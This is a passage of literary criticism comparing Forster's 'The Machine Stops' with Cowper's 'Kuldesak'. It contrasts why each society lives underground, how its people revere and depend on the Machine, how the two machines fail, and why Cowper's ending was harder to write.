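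The two societies went underground for different reasons. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction attributes the retreat in Forster's story to "a decadent turning away from nature", whereas a holocaust drove Cowper's people below. Forster's people also know that the surface exists, while Cowper's no longer have any idea of an outside world. At the start of Forster's story, people can apply to visit the surface with a respirator, but hardly anyone sees the point. Their society therefore isn't a pocket universe in the strict sense.

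Their reverence for the machine differs in the same way. Vashti knows she lives inside a machine and kisses its instruction manual, the Book of the Machine, for comfort, though Kuno has to remind her that men made it. Users come to worship the Machine as they understand it less, and the authorities make the religion official only later. In *Kuldesak* the religion comes from the machine itself, which speaks as God. Exposing the speaker might break its hold on people there, but it would make no difference to Vashti, who already knows it is a machine.

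Forster's people also depend on their Machine far more completely. It has made them so soft that Vashti finds even a short walk to an air-ship an ordeal. Cowper's Roamers steal what they need and, according to bibliomaniac2021, live in "vans" and raid as far away as Bristol. They could probably manage without their machine, which is partly why its protection is so hard to justify.

The machines differ most in how they go wrong. Forster's wears out because no one understands the whole of it any longer, and its people die when it stops. Cowper's has a few blind godeyes, but its robots still bring in the harvest "century after century", according to the jacket copy in a Biblio bookseller's listing. Its people are dying out because it is still running.

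This made Cowper's ending harder to write than Forster's. Forster could let the Machine fail and leave the future to a few exiles already living on the surface. Cowper had no people on the surface, his machine still worked, and he wanted his characters to get out alive. Somebody had to defeat the machine or change its mind in fewer than two hundred pages.
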